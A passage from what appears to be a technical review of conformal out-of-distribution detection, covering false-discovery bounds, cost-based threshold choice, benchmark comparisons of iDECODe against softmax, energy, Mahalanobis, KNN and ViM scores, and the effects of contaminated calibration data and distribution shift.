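where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For γ = 3 this is 20.5% instead of 5%, and it approaches 50% for very large batches. For an individual user it can be worse. At γ = 3, one calibration set in ten gives a false-alarm chance above about 72%.

When all inputs are in-distribution, the sum has a mean of about $2m$. The corrected test divides the sum's distance from $2m$ by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$, adds $2m$ back, and compares the result with the chi-square percentile. Dividing the whole sum by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ would also shrink the mean and make the test far too conservative.

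### Bounds on the actual share of false flags

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over batches, and the share of false flags in a particular batch can be much higher. The guarantee assumes that the user chose $q$ before seeing the results. Someone who gets too few flags at 5% and tries again at 10% no longer has the guarantee.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems. Its bound on the share of false flags holds, with a chosen confidence, at all thresholds simultaneously, so the user can pick the threshold after seeing the results. The method relies on the p-values of in-distribution inputs depending only on ranks. A computer can therefore simulate their joint distribution by ranking $k+m$ uniform random numbers, without using the images or the score.

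Repeating this many times gives a curve $G(t)$. In 90% of cases, the fraction of p-values below $t$ stays under $G(t)$ for every $t$ at once. In those cases, at most $mG(t)$ of the flags at threshold $t$ are false. For example, if $G(0.01) = 0.025$ for a batch of 1,000 inputs, at most 25 flags at threshold 0.01 are false, so if 100 inputs are flagged, at most 25% of the flags are false. Song and colleagues tighten the bound by estimating an upper limit on the number of in-distribution inputs in the batch and by using the fact that 10 extra flags can add at most 10 false ones.

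In simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000 inputs, 10% of them outliers, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, more than the target of 90. Song and colleagues also imitated an analyst who selects promising drug candidates with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and raises $q$ from 5% in steps of 5 percentage points until at least 5% of candidates qualify. The final $q$ was lower than the true share of false selections, while their bound stayed above that share. However, a bound that covers all thresholds can be conservative at the one the user picks.

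Other recent work uses extra information about the inputs. In network security, for example, attacks may cluster at certain hours, so an unusual connection at those hours deserves more suspicion. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) divides each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers are more likely. This weighting invalidates the usual guarantee, so the method pairs every input with a "mirror" input known to be in-distribution and gives both the same weight. If the tested input is also in-distribution, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value. The number of mirror inputs with the smaller p-value in their pair therefore estimates the number of false flags. The method needs one mirror input for each tested input, in addition to the calibration set, so a batch of 10,000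 requires another 10,000 in-distribution examples.

*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) instead builds localized p-values for inputs that are unusual only in their context. Such changes to the p-values can affect the guarantee. *Almost Controlled* (2026) gives a case with 32 inputs in which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with weighted conformal p-values has a false discovery rate of 11.1% instead of the target 10%. The excess is small, but it shows that the theorem for ordinary conformal p-values doesn't automatically carry over to weighted ones.

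### Setting ε from costs

Many systems have to decide on each input as it arrives and can't wait for a batch. The user must then pick ε directly, by weighing the cost of abstaining against the cost of missing an OOD input. Let $a$ be the cost of abstaining, $b$ the cost of a miss, π the share of inputs that are OOD, and $d(\varepsilon)$ the detection rate. If the false-detection rate is close to ε, the expected cost per input is

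$$a\,[(1-\pi)\varepsilon + \pi\, d(\varepsilon)] + b\,\pi\,[1 - d(\varepsilon)].$$

Raising ε pays off as long as each extra percentage point of false detections brings more than

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,a}{\pi\,(b-a)}$$

extra points of detection. As an example, take 10,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, a cost of $10 for each abstention (a few minutes of a reviewer's time), and a detector with the invented detection rates below. The total cost is:

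| ε | Detection rate | Abstentions | Total cost if a miss costs $100 | Total cost if a miss costs $500 | Total cost if a miss costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 159 | $5,590 | $21,590 | $81,590 |
| 5% | 80% | 575 | $7,750 | $15,750 | $45,750 |
| 10% | 87% | 1,077 | $12,070 | $17,270 | $36,770 |
| 20% | 93% | 2,073 | $21,430 | $24,230 | $34,730 |

The best of these four thresholds is 1%, 5% or 20%, depending on how serious a miss is, so the customary 5% isn't always the best choice. The calculation also requires π and $d(\varepsilon)$, which can't be estimated from the calibration set. A user can estimate $d(\varepsilon)$ on several OOD datasets and check whether the best ε changes much between them.

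ε is often easier to choose from the number of abstentions people can handle. If a hospital reads 10,000 scans a week and its doctors have time to check 200 extra, ε should be about 2%, or somewhat less to leave room for true detections. With 1,000 calibration scans, the Beta law gives the false-detection rate a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, or 44 scans a week. Chance differences between weeks add a standard deviation of about 14 scans. The larger error comes from the calibration set, so it stays the same every week until the hospital recalibrates.

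### Accuracy on the inputs that pass

The bound limits only how often the detector rejects in-distribution inputs, so the network may still be wrong about many of the inputs that pass. In the earlier batch of 10,000, the detector passes 9,405 in-distribution inputs and 10 OOD ones. If the network labels 90% of the in-distribution inputs correctly, it gets about 940 of them wrong, compared with the 10 missed OOD inputs.

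Abstaining may not improve accuracy on in-distribution inputs. Suppose the network classifies 90% of them correctly and the detector flags 5%. Accuracy on the rest rises to 90/95, or 94.7%, if the network would have got every flagged input wrong, but falls to 85/95, or 89.5%, if it would have got them all right. This drop is possible with an equivariance score, because an object such as a round washer is hard to orient but may be easy to recognize.

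The same problem affects other guarantees. A system might also use conformal prediction to output a set of labels that contains the right one 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that such a guarantee can fail on a selected group of inputs even if it holds overall. They fix this by calibrating the label sets only on examples that pass the same selection. A developer could run a second set of labelled in-distribution examples through the finished detector and calibrate the label sets on those it accepts. The 90% guarantee then applies to accepted in-distribution inputs, but not to OOD inputs that the detector misses.

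## Detection power compared with softmax confidence and other detectors

A developer can get the same bound on the false-detection rate for any score by ranking it against calibration data, so the bound is no reason to prefer an equivariance score. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) makes this point about existing detectors in general, including those that use softmax confidence or distances between features. A fair comparison therefore sets the same ε for every detector and measures how many OOD inputs each one flags.

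Ranking a score against calibration data doesn't improve detection. Kaur and colleagues tested their score with a single transformation, both raw and ranked. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD data, the AUROC was 92.86% for both. At a 10% false-detection rate, the detection rate was 84.18% for the raw score and 84.11% for the ranked one. Adding up the errors from five transformations raised the detection rate to 93.81%, but a detector without any guarantee could also add up errors this way.

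### Rival scores under the same bound

Most rival scores come from an ordinary classifier. The energy score uses the raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ before the softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between a classifier's raw scores, while energy also depends on their overall size. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image the raw scores 10, 2 and 1, and another image 5, −3 and −4. The differences between the scores are the same, so the softmax confidence is 99.95% for both images. The energy is −10 for the first image and −5 for the second, so the second counts as more unusual.

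Other scores use the features in the network's last layer before the class scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the features $e(x)$ are from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$\min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features of normal data vary in each direction. A deviation of 3 counts as 9 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but as 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3. The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) is the distance to the closest training features. ViM combines the raw class scores with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

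In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) turn energy and Mahalanobis scores into conformal p-values as an exploratory extension of their detector. They warn that controlling false alarms often reduces detection power, particularly if the score is weak.

Lee and colleagues point out that, for a ranked score, AUROC equals one minus the average p-value of the OOD inputs. With five projective transformations, iDECODe has an AUROC of 78.04% on CIFAR-100, so these images have an average p-value of about 0.22. A typical one is not unusual enough to flag at ε = 0.05.

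Calibration can change the detection rate if the detector ranks each input only against others in its own group. Lee and colleagues do this for object detectors, which draw a box around each object, by ranking small boxes against small ones and large boxes against large ones. In their illustration, half the boxes are small and half are large, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In-distribution objects have an average score of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and OOD objects score 2 higher on average in both groups.

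With a single threshold at a false-detection rate of 5%, all the false detections fall on small boxes. The detector catches about 76% of the OOD objects in small boxes and none in large ones, or 38% overall. With separate thresholds for small and large boxes, it catches 64% in both groups at the same false-detection rate, and the AUROC rises from 71% to 92%. Separate thresholds require calibration data for each group and a way to tell which group each new input belongs to. They can be used with any score, so they don't favour one detector over another.

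### iDECODe against softmax confidence on CIFAR-10

In their main comparison, Kaur and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and projective transformations for the score. "Detection" in the table is the detection rate at a 10% false-detection rate, and 5 and 20 are the numbers of transformations.

| OOD data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, iDECODe (5) | AUROC, iDECODe (20) | Detection, softmax | Detection, iDECODe (5) | Detection, iDECODe (20) |
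|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.86% | 95.70% | 96.50% | 55.71% | 93.81% | 97.12% |
| LSUN | 89.90% | 85.98% | 87.94% | 66.14% | 64.22% | 67.54% |
| ImageNet | 87.32% | 87.97% | 89.58% | 59.13% | 70.29% | 73.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.13% | 78.04% | 79.92% | 50.52% | 48.70% | 51.15% |
| Places365 | 83.48% | 99.98% | 99.97% | 52.77% | 99.97% | 100.0% |

With 20 transformations, iDECODe has the higher detection rate on all five datasets, but softmax confidence has the higher AUROC on LSUN and CIFAR-100. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-detection rates from 0% to 100%, so softmax confidence must detect more OOD images on these two datasets at some other false-detection rates. Kaur and colleagues don't give detection rates at false-detection rates of 1% or 5%, which are more common in practice.

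iDECODe leads on CIFAR-100 by only 0.63 percentage points. If the test used 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, sampling alone would give each detection rate a standard error of about 0.5 points. The spread Kaur and colleagues report covers the random draw of transformations but not the training of the network, which could also shift the result. With five transformations, iDECODe is behind on CIFAR-100 and LSUN. Its large, clear gains are on house numbers and Places365, and image content doesn't easily explain the Places365 result.

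The softmax baseline may also be weaker than usual. Kaur and colleagues froze the encoder that had learned to predict transformations and trained a small classifier on its features, which reached 91.46% accuracy. This has the advantage that both detectors use the same features, but softmax confidence normally comes from a network whose features were trained to separate the classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had an AUROC of 91.9% on house numbers and 87.2% on CIFAR-100 before they added a rotation task. iDECODe would still beat that classifier on house numbers, but on CIFAR-100 it would trail by about 7 points instead of 3. This comparison is rough because the networks differ.

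Kaur and colleagues did not include an energy, Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score in this test, although they cite the first two. The results therefore compare iDECODe with the simplest baseline, not with the detectors a developer would have considered in 2022.

With the roles reversed and house numbers as the normal data, iDECODe with five transformations detected only 40.75% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a 10% false-detection rate, although its AUROC was 86.35%. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it detected 64.22% of LSUN images, despite a slightly lower AUROC of 85.98%. This pattern would occur if some normal images had very high scores and raised the threshold, as symmetrical objects can. A 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down, and a 6 turns into a 9. These results also show why the detection rate at the chosen ε is more useful than AUROC.

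### One normal class, and audio

Kaur and colleagues also ran the one-class test of Golan and El-Yaniv, in which a single class counts as normal. Softmax confidence can't be used here, because a classifier with one class always assigns it 100%. The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and over 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes. Every detector except the first predicts which transformation was applied to an image, and CSI also uses contrastive learning.

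| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 58.8% | 63.1% |
| Golan and El-Yaniv | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| GOAD | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| Rotation and translation prediction | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| CSI | 89.97% | 89.6% |
| iDECODe, 1 transformation | 90.82% | 80.31% |
| iDECODe, 5 transformations | 91.19% | 80.66% |

iDECODe has the highest mean on CIFAR-10, but one class accounts for most of its lead. With airplanes as the normal class it reaches 86.46%, compared with 77.5% for the detector that predicts rotations and translations. Over the other nine classes, the means of these two detectors differ by only about 0.2 points.

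iDECODe's lead over CSI depends on the network. Tack and colleagues reported 94.3% for CSI on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Kaur and colleagues reran CSI with the WideResNet used for iDECODe and earlier detectors, and got 89.97%. Using one network for all detectors is fair, but a developer can choose the network that suits each detector. On the CIFAR-100 groups, where both detectors used a ResNet-18, CSI was ahead by 9 points on average and scored higher in 19 of the 20 groups. The exception was trees, where iDECODe got 98.28% and CSI got 97.5%. On invertebrates other than insects, iDECODe got 59.94% and CSI got 81.5%.

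The audio experiment is a cleaner comparison with softmax confidence, because both scores came from the same classifier. Kaur and colleagues divided 20 kinds of sound into four sets of five, with similar sounds in the same set. They trained a classifier on one set at a time and treated the other three as OOD. With 20 masks per recording, iDECODe had the higher AUROC on all four sets:

| Normal data | Softmax confidence | iDECODe, 20 masks |
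|---|---|---|
| Set 0 (guitars, clapping, cymbals) | 59.39% | 66.21% |
| Set 1 (engines, fire, dishes) | 53.77% | 56.18% |
| Set 2 (piano, rain, glass) | 58.04% | 61.13% |
| Set 3 (footsteps, wind, writing) | 50.07% | 56.83% |
| Mean | 55.32% | 60.09% |

The improvement is consistent, but with AUROCs this close to chance, neither detector would be useful in practice.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Kaur and colleagues tested whether iDECODe detects such images, using four standard attacks on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attacks targeted the classifiers and not the separate network that computes the equivariance score. For the first classifier, a ResNet, the AUROCs were:

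| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM examples | 99.94% | 98.91% | 78.06% | 93.90% |
| Autoencoders on each layer | 97.24% | 94.93% | 78.19% | 74.29% |
| iDECODe, 5 transformations | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 95.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector, which was trained on FGSM examples, does better than iDECODe on FGSM and on BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. iDECODe does better on the other two attacks, although it wasn't trained on any adversarial examples. On the second classifier, a DenseNet, iDECODe's AUROC was between 95.0% and 96.2%.

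These results are surprisingly good, because the attacked images are CIFAR-10 photographs with only small changes. iDECODe still separates them from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs far better than it separates CIFAR-100 images, on which its AUROC was 78.04%. Its results are also nearly the same for all four attacks. The score may depend on fine noise in the pixels, or on some difference in how the attacked images were prepared. Testing photographs with random noise of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations, but Kaur and colleagues report no such test.

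Testing against fixed attacks doesn't establish robustness, because an attacker who knows the detector can look for changes that fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score low.

The same limit applies to *TriScore*, which states that its test attacks don't adapt to the detector. Its detector combines energy, closeness to a decision boundary and stability under transformations. On attacked images, it had a higher mean AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested, and it ranked first in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and network.

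### OpenOOD and the corrected AUROC

The experiments with iDECODe date from 2022, and researchers have since compared most detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed datasets and networks. It divides OOD data into near and far by how similar its content is to the normal data. For CIFAR-10, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD data, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes from Places365 as far-OOD data. By this division, iDECODe's largest gains over softmax confidence were on far-OOD data, and its lowest AUROC was on near-OOD data.

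Novello and colleagues used OpenOOD to show how far benchmark figures can be off because of limited test data. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-detection rate across all thresholds. The false-detection rates are estimated from a finite set of normal test images. If those images happen to score low, the estimates are too low and the area is too large. A conformal detector's false-detection rate varies between calibration sets for the same reason: each set is a finite sample.

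The corrected AUROC replaces each estimated false-detection rate with an upper bound, using the method of Bates and colleagues for calibration-conditional p-values. With a chosen probability, such as 99%, all the bounds hold at once. The correction moves the curve to the right, so the area under it shrinks. With a ResNet-18 and 99% confidence, the results for five of the 18 detectors were as follows, with the ordinary AUROC first and the corrected one second:

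| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.68% / 86.56% | 91.00% / 89.98% | 83.30% / 81.85% |
| Energy | 86.93% / 85.90% | 91.74% / 90.90% | 82.57% / 81.10% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.72% / 85.49% | 90.20% / 89.09% | 62.51% / 60.68% |
| KNN | 90.70% / 89.69% | 93.10% / 92.19% | 81.75% / 80.27% |
| ViM | 88.51% / 87.42% | 93.14% / 92.25% | 78.81% / 77.20% |

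The correction lowers the score of every detector in this table by a similar amount, 1 to 2 points, so their order doesn't change. Many new detectors are reported to be the best by a smaller margin than that. On ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark whose test sets are generally much smaller, the corrections were larger and more variable.

A corrected AUROC adjusts the false-detection rates but leaves the detection rates as measured, although these also come from a finite sample. It doesn't show how the detector would perform on other OOD datasets or after the network is retrained. It is useful for certifying a single detector, where a cautious figure is better than an optimistic one, but less useful for deciding which of two detectors is better, because both are tested on the same images and luck affects them in similar ways.

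Novello and colleagues also used OOD scores to build conformal sets of labels for CIFAR-10. At a target coverage of 99.5%, the sets contained 1.85 labels on average with a Mahalanobis score and 2.44 with softmax confidence. At 95% coverage, the Mahalanobis score no longer gave smaller sets.

None of the 18 detectors in the OpenOOD test uses an equivariance score. iDECODe's best reported AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 83.08%, with rotations. In the OpenOOD test, KNN had a mean AUROC of 90.70% on near-OOD data, and softmax confidence had 87.68%. Those means also include TinyImageNet and come from a different network, but the gap is large enough that iDECODe would be unlikely to lead on near-OOD data today.

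### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use ImageNet-1k as the normal data, which has a thousand classes and larger images. Kaur and colleagues didn't test iDECODe at this scale. A table in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares several detectors on the same five OOD datasets:

| Score | SSB-Hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
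| Softmax confidence | 76.88% | 84.41% | 94.02% | 86.07% |
| Energy | 77.03% | 86.10% | 97.36% | 87.95% |
| KNN | 75.14% | 87.66% | 96.30% | 88.86% |
| ViM | 76.48% | 90.24% | 99.25% | 90.31% |

ViM is almost perfect on the plant photographs of iNaturalist. But on SSB-Hard, the hardest of these datasets, it does no better than softmax confidence, the baseline Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed ten years ago.

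The ranking of feature-based scores changes with the network and the data. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the Mahalanobis score had a mean AUROC of 74.25% on the far-OOD data for ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, compared with 85.23% for softmax confidence and 89.47% for energy. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark and tests 21 detectors on it. A score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network in that test.

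Even so, no detector did well on that benchmark. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%. Depending on which inputs count as positive, this is either the share of OOD inputs missed at a 5% false-detection rate or the false-detection rate when 95% of OOD inputs are caught. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also found that cleaning 11 other OOD datasets lowered their average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so some of the apparent errors on earlier benchmarks came from the test data.

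Vision-language detectors use a model such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to place matching images and texts close together. According to *What Remains OOD?* (2026), the first such detector, MCM, compares an image with the names of the normal classes. NegLabel adds "negative" labels for things outside those classes, and an image that matches a negative label better than any class name is probably OOD. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) improves the choice of negative labels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the resulting detector had an AUROC of 91.81% on CIFAR-100 and 100.00% on handwritten digits. With ImageNet-1k as the normal data, its AUROC on NINCO was 84.16%, below ViM's 90.24%, though the two detectors may use different underlying networks.

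These detectors are not direct substitutes for iDECODe because they need class names and a model trained on a huge range of captioned images, probably including many of the objects in the OOD datasets. A developer with unlabelled scans from an unusual sensor may have neither. If suitable names and a model are available, the developer could also rank this score against calibration data.

*TriScore*, which includes an equivariance score among its three signals, is the closest thing to a test of such a score on OpenOOD. The combined detector was the best under attack but only competitive on the standard OOD datasets, and its overall result doesn't show how well transformations work alone. Rouzoumka and colleagues, who compare equivariance in diffusion models, used a different test, applying a network trained on photographs of faces to CIFAR-scale near-OOD and far-OOD data. They report that it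 matched or beat other recent diffusion-based detectors, but this doesn't show how it compares with KNN or ViM.

### Do classifier-based detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to most of the rival scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier's confidence shows whether it is unsure which known class to choose, and distances between features show whether the features are unusual, but neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained to separate cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If an airplane happens to have features that the network uses to tell cats from dogs, the network will classify it with confidence.

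An experiment with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks shows the problem with features. When the network was shown dogs, their features largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

With networks trained on ImageNet-1k, they separated two causes of error. To estimate how much information the features contain about OOD inputs, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on both normal and OOD features. It still made errors on difficult datasets, which suggests that the features lacked some of that information. The Mahalanobis score did much worse than the oracle, mostly because it also used directions that carry no information about the OOD data. Keeping only the most informative directions improved it by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse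 on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what OOD inputs to expect.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. On striped textures, all the scores were close to chance. Averaged over 14 models, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of OOD images at a 5% false-detection rate.

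Detection improves only slowly with model size. Even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data, Li and colleagues attribute more than 5% error to missing information. Combining features with confidence helped on only some datasets. Training on example outliers improved detection on most datasets but lowered the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

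Modelling the normal data directly doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, the normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector based on a perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 85.5%. A score that increases with $x$ reaches 92.1%, the best possible, because it doesn't raise false alarms on low values. But choosing that score requires knowing that OOD values tend to be high.

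The argument is strongest for near-OOD data, where the features often overlap. It is less damaging for far-OOD data, where scores that measure the "wrong" thing often exceed 95%. The claim that some errors are irreducible also goes further than the experiment supports, because the oracle is a linear classifier on the last layer of features, and information could survive in a non-linear form or in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues agree that layers trained for a task may discard what distinguishes unknown objects, so they compute their distances from features before the task-specific layers. In their tests, these features separated unknown objects best, and detection quickly got worse in later layers.

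Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, calls the argument complementary to his own findings. He tested a detector that switches off parts of a document classifier and measures how its features respond. On one test its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, because the benchmark was flawed. Its "OOD" class, memos, was in both the network's training data and the detector's examples of normal data. After he removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Researchers should therefore check that a benchmark's OOD data is actually out of distribution before concluding that a detector measures the wrong thing.

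The corrected results still support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled OOD examples could distinguish OOD from normal inputs using the network's responses, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector trained only on normal data matched it. Using the responses also didn't meaningfully improve on a plain Mahalanobis score from the same network, which had an AUROC of 0.937 on memos. Balachandran disturbed the network rather than the input, so this isn't a direct test of equivariance, but it shows that a detector needing 26 runs of the network may not beat one needing a single run.

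Comparing a classifier's predictions before and after a rotation has the same weakness as softmax confidence. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat because their features overlap, it may do so at every angle. A network that predicts rotations doesn't depend on class features, but its score reflects whether it can identify the image's orientation, which is also only a proxy for whether the image is out of distribution. A developer can measure how much the rotation score adds by computing a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score from the same network, ranking both against the same calibration set, and comparing their detection rates at the chosen ε.

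## When calibration data and new inputs are not exchangeable

The bound on the false-detection rate assumes that the calibration inputs and a normal new input are exchangeable. A developer can break this assumption through the way they handle the data, and the inputs can also change after calibration. (Video frames and sensor readings, which depend on each other over time, need methods of their own.)

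### Mistakes in handling the data

Calibrating on training images often happens late in a project, when a developer retrains the network on all available data, including the calibration set. A downloaded network can cause the same problem if its makers trained it on a public dataset that contains the calibration images. The detector then flags too many ordinary images. Developers can detect this by measuring the false-detection rate on a held-out test set from the original source, where it should be near ε. The fix is to keep the calibration images out of every training run and recompute their scores whenever the network changes.

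Using the calibration set to choose the transformations or the loss is less harmful. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good scores and keeps the one that flags the most OOD images at ε = 0.05. This favours scores whose threshold happened to come out low. In the worst case, where the 20 scores are independent and the developer always picks the one with the lowest threshold, the expected false-detection rate is about 6.4% with 1,000 calibration images and 9.7% with 100. Real candidates resemble each other, so the excess over 5% is usually smaller. Setting the threshold on a second calibration set, used only after the choice, removes the excess.

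The choice of ε can cause a similar problem. If an operator sees a p-value of 0.06 for a suspicious image and raises ε to 0.07 to catch it, the bound for ε = 0.07 doesn't apply, because the operator would have picked another value for another image. An operator willing to raise ε as far as 0.10 can have a false-detection rate of 10%. The operator should fix ε in advance or use the calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues, which cover all thresholds at once.

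Medical datasets often contain several scans per patient, and photo collections contain near-identical photos of the same scene. If a developer splits medical data image by image, some patients end up in both the training set and the calibration set. Suppose half the calibration scans come from patients in the training set, and these scans score on average one standard deviation lower than scans from new patients. With normally distributed scores and ε = 0.05, the detector then flags 9% of normal scans from new patients. Testing on data from the same split won't reveal the problem, because half of the test scans also come from patients in the training set. To avoid this, the developer has to split the data by patient before training.

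Repeated scans of the same patients in the calibration set mainly affect the false-detection rate at small thresholds. In an extreme case, the set contains ten identical scans from each of 100 patients. A normal scan from a new patient scores higher than all of them with probability 1/101, and its p-value is then 1/1001. At ε = 0.002, the false-detection rate is about 1%, five times the intended bound, but at ε = 0.05 it is 4.95%, which is within the bound. Keeping one randomly chosen scan per patient restores the bound at all thresholds.

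### OOD inputs in the calibration set

Few developers check thousands of calibration images by hand, so some OOD inputs may slip in. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that this usually lowers the false-detection rate. With $n_0$ normal and $n_1$ OOD inputs in the calibration set,

$$P(p \le \varepsilon) \le \varepsilon - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\Big(1 - \varepsilon - \mathbb{E}[\hat F_1(q)]\Big),$$

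where $q$ is the score threshold and $\hat F_1(q)$ is the share of the OOD calibration inputs that score at most $q$.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration images are OOD and all of them score above the threshold. At ε = 0.05 the detector flags images that score higher than about the 50th-highest calibration score. Only about 20 of the 970 normal calibration images score that high, so the false-detection rate is about 2.1%. The OOD images also raise the threshold, which lowers the detection rate. The false-detection rate can rise above ε only if OOD images tend to score lower than normal ones, as happened with house numbers under generative models. Even if all 30 score below the threshold, the bound rises only from 5% to 5.15%.

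Deleting the highest scores to clean the calibration set also removes difficult normal images. If a set of 1,000 scores was already clean, removing the top 30 raises the false-detection rate from 5% to about 7.8%.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check only the highest-scoring images and remove those that are OOD. They tested this with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and six OOD datasets, including house numbers and CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over the six datasets at ε = 0.01. Detection rates are relative to the rate with the uncleaned set.

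| Calibration set | False-detection rate with 1% / 3% / 5% OOD | Relative detection rate with 1% / 3% / 5% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 0.8% / 0.5% / 0.4% | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Highest scores deleted | 1.7% / 2.7% / 3.6% | 1.66 / 2.79 / 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked by a person | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 1.17 / 1.52 / 1.79 |
| Perfectly clean | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.9% | 1.17 / 1.55 / 1.96 |

Deleting the highest scores failed even though the number deleted matched the true number of OOD images. Checking 50 images recovered most of the lost detections. Checking 50 random images and calibrating on the normal ones among them would be useless here, because no p-value could fall below 1/51, or about 2%.

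With an equivariance score, whoever checks the calibration set has to keep normal objects whose orientation is hard to tell, such as round washers, because they will also appear among the new inputs.

### A new camera or season

New inputs can change while the calibration set stays the same. A hospital may replace its scanner, or snow may hide the cues that a network uses to determine a street scene's orientation. If normal inputs then score higher, more of them exceed the old threshold.

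Suppose the scores of normal inputs have a normal distribution and the calibration set is large. At ε = 0.05 the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If all the scores rise by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations above the new mean, and the detector flags

$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - 0.5) = 12.6\%$$

of these inputs. Other shifts give:

| Change in normal scores (standard deviations) | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
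|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| +0.25 | 8.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| +1 | 26.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |

An upward shift in scores increases the false-detection rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the rate by 5 at ε = 0.05 and by 18 at ε = 0.001. A downward shift reduces false detections, but if the scores of OOD inputs fall too, the detector misses more of them.

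Such a change usually shows up as a jump in the number of flags, most of them from one camera or site. If the classifier still works on the new images, the developer can keep the network and replace only the calibration set, using normal images from the new camera.

### How much validity a shift can cost

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage when data are not exchangeable, without assuming a normal distribution. Its theorem is about prediction sets, but it also applies to detection, because a prediction set misses the true answer when that answer's score is too high, and a detector flags an input when the input's score is too high. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) proves a similar correspondence between prediction sets and p-values.

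Let $S$ be the list of the $k$ calibration scores followed by the new score, and let $S^i$ be the same list with the new score and the $i$-th calibration score swapped. Then

$$\text{false-detection rate} \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_{TV}(S, S^i).$$

The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

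The proof swaps a randomly chosen score from the $k+1$ scores with the last one. Whatever the scores are, each is equally likely to end up in last place, so the score there is among the top fraction ε with probability at most ε. Undoing a swap changes the probability of any event by at most $d_{TV}(S, S^i)$, and averaging over the possible swaps gives the bound.

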